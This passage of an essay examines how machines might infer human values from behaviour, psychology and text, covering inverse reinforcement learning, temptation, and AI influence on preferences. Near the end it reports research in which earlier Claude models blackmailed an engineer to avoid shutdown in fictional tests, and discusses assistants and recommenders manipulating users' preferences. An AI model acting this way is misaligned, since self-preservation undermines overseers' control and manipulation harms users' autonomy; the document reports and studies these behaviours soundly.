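score = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

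The average score was 0.85. If a man gives the same answer again 80 per cent of the time, a simulation with this score matches his answer 68 per cent of the time. The simulations were less accurate at predicting what people would do in games with real money.

Answers to unfamiliar questions are harder to predict. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with simulations built from detailed information about each of them. The simulations were about 75 per cent accurate, the same as simulations given only basic facts such as age and sex. The detailed simulations' answers correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2, though this was higher than for the basic simulations. Predictions about groups were much more successful. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of 70 survey experiments,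 and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was about as high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so it was not just due to memorised results. The model tended to overestimate the size of the effects, though.

Language models have improved a great deal since these studies, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but two difficulties would remain even for a much better model. First, people in a survey experiment typically read something and answer a question, so their answers are closer to a forecast or a first reaction than to a judgement after two years. A perfect simulation of the students in the housing lottery would have repeated their mistaken prediction that the house would matter a lot. Second, the famous cases can no longer serve as tests, because any large language model has been trained on accounts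 of the kibbutz and any evolutionary psychologist has read them.

When a new condition has no close precedent, the program has to determine which familiar situations are like it. A theory of drives should help, since it is supposed to identify which resemblances matter. But models trained on human writing may acquire much of the same knowledge without the theory, because that writing covers a huge variety of lives, including those in monasteries, boarding schools, army camps and communes.

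### A fair test

Suppose a government plans 40 small housing developments where families share a kitchen, a garden and daytime childcare, and twice as many families apply as there are homes. A lottery would decide who gets a place. The families who miss out are the comparison group, since on average they should be as fond of communal living as the winners.

Before anyone moves in, several teams would submit their predictions to an independent referee. One team would consist of evolutionary psychologists, and another would use a language model with no evolutionary theory in its instructions. The families would predict their own reactions. A simple baseline would assume that people will feel about each arrangement as residents of existing shared housing do. Every set of predictions would have to include the share of families who will want to keep each arrangement after three months and after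 two years, and how that share will depend on circumstances, such as whether a family has relatives in the same development. The questions should include some on which the teams disagree.

After two years, the referee would offer every family an ordinary home of similar quality and pay for the move. This matters because what people choose when leaving costs them nothing is better evidence than a number on a satisfaction scale. The researchers would also have to trace anyone who had already left. The referee could then score each team by

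skill = 1 − (team's average squared error / baseline's average squared error)

If 70 per cent of families want to keep the childcare and 30 per cent the kitchen, a baseline prediction of 50 per cent for both has an average squared error of 400. Theorists who predicted 80 and 40 per cent would have an error of 100 and a skill of 0.75. If the families had predicted 60 and 70 per cent, their error would be 850 and their skill about −1.1, which is worse than the baseline. The referee would score predictions about particular families separately.

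The theorists might win only because they are sensible and know a lot about families. To test whether the theory itself helps, the referee could run the same language model twice, once with the theorists' account of the relevant drives and once with an equally long account of ordinary research on housing. If the model made better predictions with the account of drives across most of the 40 developments, and did so again in a country with different customs, the theory would have added something the model had not already learned from human writing. The predictions should cover the children's reactions as well as their parents', since the children of Baram would have kept the system their parents voted to end.

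## What a machine could learn about human values from psychology

A machine that works for one person can learn a good deal about what she wants by watching her and asking her. Psychology is worth adding only if the machine can learn something from it that watching and asking would miss. Computer scientists have studied what behaviour alone can reveal, and their results show fairly precisely what it leaves out.

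### Working out goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* runs in the other direction: the program observes behaviour and looks for rewards that would make it sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had developed very similar methods independently. A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often:

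probability of choosing a ∝ e^(αQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing a, and α measures how reliably they choose the better option. If one of two routes is better by 1, a driver takes it 73 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when α is 3.

The method works well for choosing roads. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without needing a theory of why they have those preferences. The inferred preferences improved its suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

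However, even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many different rewards. Recall the walk from the bus stop past the corner to the bakery door, where a cake worth 10 gave the three places values of 8.1, 9 and 10. We can replace the walker's rewards with others according to the rule

new reward = old reward + 0.9 × V(next place) − V(present place)

Each step along the route now has a reward of 0, as does eating the cake (10 − 10). Turning back at the corner has a reward of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. A woman with these rewards gets nothing from cake and only dislikes leaving her route, but she behaves exactly like a woman who loves cake. If the bakery moves to the other end of the street, the cake-lover will turn round, while the other woman has no reason to.

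A program that explains someone's past behaviour perfectly may therefore still fail to predict how they will respond to new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines a similar problem about beliefs, namely what an agent might do in new conditions when several pictures of the world fit its past choices. Observing the person in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove much of the ambiguity about rewards. Researchers can also assume some of the rewards in advance, but Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

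### Four readings of a dieter

Helen is on a diet. She never buys cake, but she eats a slice whenever a colleague brings some to the office. Most of us would say that she wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a machine could not reach this conclusion from her behaviour alone, even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation.

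A person can be modelled as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and errors. The machine observes only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

| Reading | What Helen wants | How she chooses | Best help at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake at the office, none from the supermarket | Always takes the best option | Offer her a slice |
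| Perverse | Cake from the supermarket, none at the office | Always takes the worst option | Keep the cake away |
| Aimless | Nothing | Follows fixed habits | None |
| Tempted | No cake anywhere | Overrates a treat in front of her | Keep the cake away |

Watching Helen in more places would not help, because we could extend the perverse and aimless readings to cover whatever she did there. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about how much harm this ignorance could do. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

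Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The tempted reading has to specify how much Helen overrates treats, and how this depends on hunger, company and the kind of cake. The aimless reading needs only a program that predicts what she does. Even if the shortest such program refers to a wish to lose weight, the aimless reading can include the whole program and treat the "wish" as part of the mechanism behind her actions. There is also a reversed version of the tempted reading, in which Helen wants as much cake as possible but plans as if she wanted the opposite. Turning one version into the other takes little more than two minus signs, so they are too close in simplicity for us to choose between them on that basis.

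The proof reasonably assumes a programming language in which steps like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that sensible readings are more complicated than the silly ones, but they argue for this without proving it. The mirror-image reading is a problem even if that claim is wrong.

People read one another's motives every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would need them too.

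### Typical drives and typical errors

Evolution cannot rule out the perverse reading, because natural selection acts on what animals do and cannot favour one description of the same behaviour over another. The perverse Helen is described as always choosing the worst option, but she behaves exactly like the rational Helen, so she would leave just as many descendants.

A related idea is to infer people's goals by treating their apparent errors as choices that made sense in the ancestral environment. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

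Looking inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She might want his money, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win. Staying in the hand makes sense if she wants money and thinks her cards are better, or if she wants to lose and infers from Bob's confidence that his cards are better. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Someone who could read her thoughts like a program, and knew what its symbols stood for, might see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. The complete account of the brain's reward circuits that Byrnes hopes for would help with this. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) include inferring the brain's reward functions among the ways neuroscience could make AI safer, but they say many of the proposals they review are at a very early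 stage.

Psychologists already know a lot about typical errors. People tend to overrate whatever is immediate, and *hyperbolic discounting* is one description of how. A reward after a delay of d days counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full amount. If k is 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because they feel like $3.44 and $3.23.

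This fits Helen quite well. Say that a slice of cake gives her 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of regret and harm to her health the next day. At the office, the slice seems worth 6 − 10/2, or 1, so she eats it. In the supermarket she is thinking about tomorrow's cake, which under the same preferences seems worth 6/2 − 10/3, or about −0.33, so she leaves it on the shelf.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences and errors together. They gave it three episodes in which a simulated person ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their program, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the person had taken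 a longer route there that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café.

Both figures are barely above half. The experiment shows that an assumption about errors can reverse the conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the new conclusion is right. Evans and colleagues themselves want better standards than agreement with human judges.

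The machine would also have to know whether Helen foresees her own weakness. A dieter who does may take a longer route home to avoid the bakery, while one who doesn't will keep passing it and going in. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* explains that this complication arises with every kind of discounting except exponential, in which each further day of delay shrinks a reward by the same fraction. The paper gives the example of someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise, but later would rather go home. Psychologists can study how well people anticipate such changes of mind and give the machine realistic figures.

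### Craving, enjoyment or endorsement

With enough effort, psychologists could measure how strongly Helen craves the cake, how much she enjoys it and what she thinks about it the next morning, but they still could not determine which of these the machine should serve. If we add up the cake's effects without discounting, we get 6 − 10, or −4, and conclude that eating it is a mistake. This calculation favors what Helen wants when she plans over what she wants when the cake is in front of her, and the measurements don't require us to do that.

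*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. It draws on a large body of research to show that these layers exist and can conflict, but notes that it is unclear which one should have authority.

Psychologists could ask people which motive they think should count, but the answers may differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and between people in the same culture. In one study, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. If nearly everyone said that the machine should support Helen's diet, its designers would have a sensible default, but it could still be wrong for Helen, who may have decided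 that cake with her colleagues is the one exception that makes the diet bearable.

The obvious approach is to ask her when she is neither hungry nor feeling guilty. But by choosing that moment, the designers have already decided that her considered opinion counts for more than her craving, which is a moral decision, though probably the right one.

### How long a starting guess matters

Before the machine knows Helen well, it has to assume something about her. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposes basing its first guess about human values on neuroscience and psychology, then refining that guess by observation. With a better first guess, the machine would need fewer examples and so would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) adds human elaborations such as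 gift-giving and storytelling to the mammalian values that Sarma and Hay had proposed as a starting point.

A simple calculation shows how long such a guess would matter. Let the machine estimate how much Helen values an evening alone. People's true values vary around an average, m, with a variance of 1. Each observation of Helen gives her true value plus random noise with a variance of 4, because what she does on a given evening also depends on the weather, her work and her mood. After n observations with an average of x, the best estimate is

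estimate = (n × x + 4 × m) / (n + 4)

| Observations of Helen | Weight on her own data | Expected squared error with the guess | Expected squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No estimate |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

After one evening, the guess reduces the error to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but after 36 evenings it makes little difference. The effect of a bad guess also fades, but slowly. If the psychologists set m too high by 2, the estimate will on average still be too high by 1 after four evenings and by 0.2 after 36. This is a good reason to check the psychology first. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to repeat the key studies of human emotion and motivation before anyone builds on them, and note that experts still dispute how far emotions are innate.

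The calculation assumes that the noise is random and cancels out. Temptation doesn't cancel out, so after seeing Helen eat 36 slices of cake at the office, the machine would only be more confident in a wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that her preference stays the same while the machine watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect choosers treats their way of behaving as fixed, but someone who has just moved to a new city may still be learning how she likes to spend her evenings.

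Some preferences never show in behaviour. Helen has never had to choose whether doctors should keep her alive in a permanent coma. If she has never mentioned her wishes either, n is 0 and the estimate stays at m, however unusual those wishes are.

A machine's first guess about what a person wants can come from sources other than evolutionary psychology. If 10,000 people have said what they would want in a coma, their average answer is a better starting point than anything we could deduce from our ancestors' life on the savannah. An evolutionary guess is more useful in situations nobody has experienced, though it is also hardest to check there.

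### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) thinks a machine can often do better than the average, even for preferences people never reveal. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin surely values other things, such as health. People want many things because of what they lead to, so a few basic values can imply preferences about thousands of outcomes, including some that have never happened.

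In his formula, the value of an outcome, o, is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. We can write its impact on another outcome, x, as

impact = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In one of his examples, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, and she believes the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 85 to 95 per cent. The impact is 100 × 0.10, or 10. If she also dislikes the sore arm, so that r is −2, the vaccination is worth 8 to her. A crude program given only her visit to the clinic might infer that she finds injections rewarding. A program using the formula could predict that she would skip the vaccine if it stopped working, and that she would want protection from a disease nobody has yet caught.

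The method does less well with unusual tastes. Victor lives beside a harbour and loves the sound of its foghorn. The council plans to replace it with a radio signal. Given that Victor values sleep and the safety of sailors, a machine calculates that the change is worth 5 to him, because the nights will be quieter and the ships just as safe. But losing the sound is in itself worth −30 to him, so the total is −25 and he will fight the plan. The machine could not have inferred the −30 from his other values, because r is what remains after counting an outcome's effects on everything else he values. It would have needed Victor to tell it, or data showing that he opens the window on foggy nights.

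Once the machine knows that Victor values the foghorn, it can use the formula to predict that he would like a good recording and would hesitate to move inland. De Font-Reaulx is therefore right that a machine need not observe each value separately, but how much observation this saves depends on how many things a person values for their own sake. Evolutionary psychology can suggest some that most people share, but neither it nor the formula would reveal that Victor values the foghorn.

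Values that began as means to something else are also hard to predict. Allport's banker first loved the sea because it earned him a living. A machine that had correctly inferred this when he was young would have wrongly predicted that he would stop caring about the sea when he changed jobs.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about false beliefs. If a man smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the formula gives one answer when it uses his beliefs and another when it uses the facts. The machine could calculate both, but the formula does not determine which to act on.

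### Text, ratings and written principles

The companies that build today's language models generally start with human writing rather than a list of evolved drives. The models first learn to predict an enormous quantity of text, including diaries, advice columns, novels about temptation and the literature of evolutionary psychology. Developers then train them on ratings from people who compare answers and say which they prefer. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, and it also requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what is good for them.

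Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how well short-term ratings persist. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks to versions of a model with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve.

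Wanting had begun to separate from liking, as it does far more severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. A company that relied on first impressions would train its models to pursue friendship with users too strongly.

Developers also write principles for their models, such as Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how its model Claude should behave. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments in reducing such behaviour. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a similar dilemma did the right thing.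 This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also gave good ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.

Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice in line with the constitution worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why these methods work, and tested them in only a limited range of situations. But one would expect these results from the problem of Helen's cake, because a good action fits many possible motives and an explanation rules some of them out.

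These experiments taught a model to act on principles its developers had chosen. Finding out what Helen or Victor values is a different task, for which a model can combine its general knowledge with what that person tells it, much as the simulations of individual people do.

This probably makes an evolutionary model of human values unnecessary for most purposes, because the models already pick up most of its content from human writing. A separate theory might still help where the other sources are weak. People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, babies don't write, and raters may favour an answer because it triggers a drive. Someone who thought of friendship as a drive that a few simple cues can set off would have been wary of the eager chatbots from the start. However, the distinction between wanting and liking justifies much the same caution without reference to human ancestors.

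A model can also represent what people value without acting on those values. A model with a perfect account of Helen's weakness could use that account to help her keep to her diet or to sell her cake.

### When the machine changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who is in much the same position as Helen. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget this and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but the outcome might have horrified her at the beginning.

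Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model allows the machine's actions to change the person's reward function. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. The first one also turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Showing him ten in a row scores −100 + 9 × 100, or 800, by the standards he has at each moment, while leaving him alone scores 0. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommendation system trained to maximise clicks over time in effect adds up rewards this way.

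A machine that judged everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one forever. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. Each either risked influence that people would not want or made the machine too cautious to be useful. One cautious rule allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences Bob might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the machine would often do nothing.

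Experiments suggest that conversations with AI already change what people say they value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of ten minutes or less temporarily moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the rating scale. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found lasting changes in moral judgement. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, but they chose immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade.

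A machine that tries to learn people's values by talking to them may alter their answers in the process. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring people's values before the conversation, by some independent method, or again after a delay.

A machine that ignored all changes in what people want would also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant learning only from someone's past gives no weight to the person they are becoming. In its simulations, people did worse the more firmly assistants held them to their old preferences, and faster updating could reduce the harm. But an assistant that updates quickly will also quickly accept changes it caused itself.

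Kanwal and Tran think some influence is unavoidable and propose limits on it. For example, a machine should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and people should still approve of the result later. Alice did approve, so later approval alone would not have protected her. Kanwal and Tran therefore also propose limits on manipulation and want people's preferences to rest on accurate beliefs.

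Psychologists could help enforce such limits. They could measure how fast Helen's wishes are changing, whether the change lasts through a month without the machine, and whether it came from new information or from a stronger craving. If she gives up her diet and is happy about it two years later, these measurements would help her friends judge whether the machine had worn down her resolve or helped her stop worrying about her weight. Her friends would also have to decide how much worry about her weight was reasonable.
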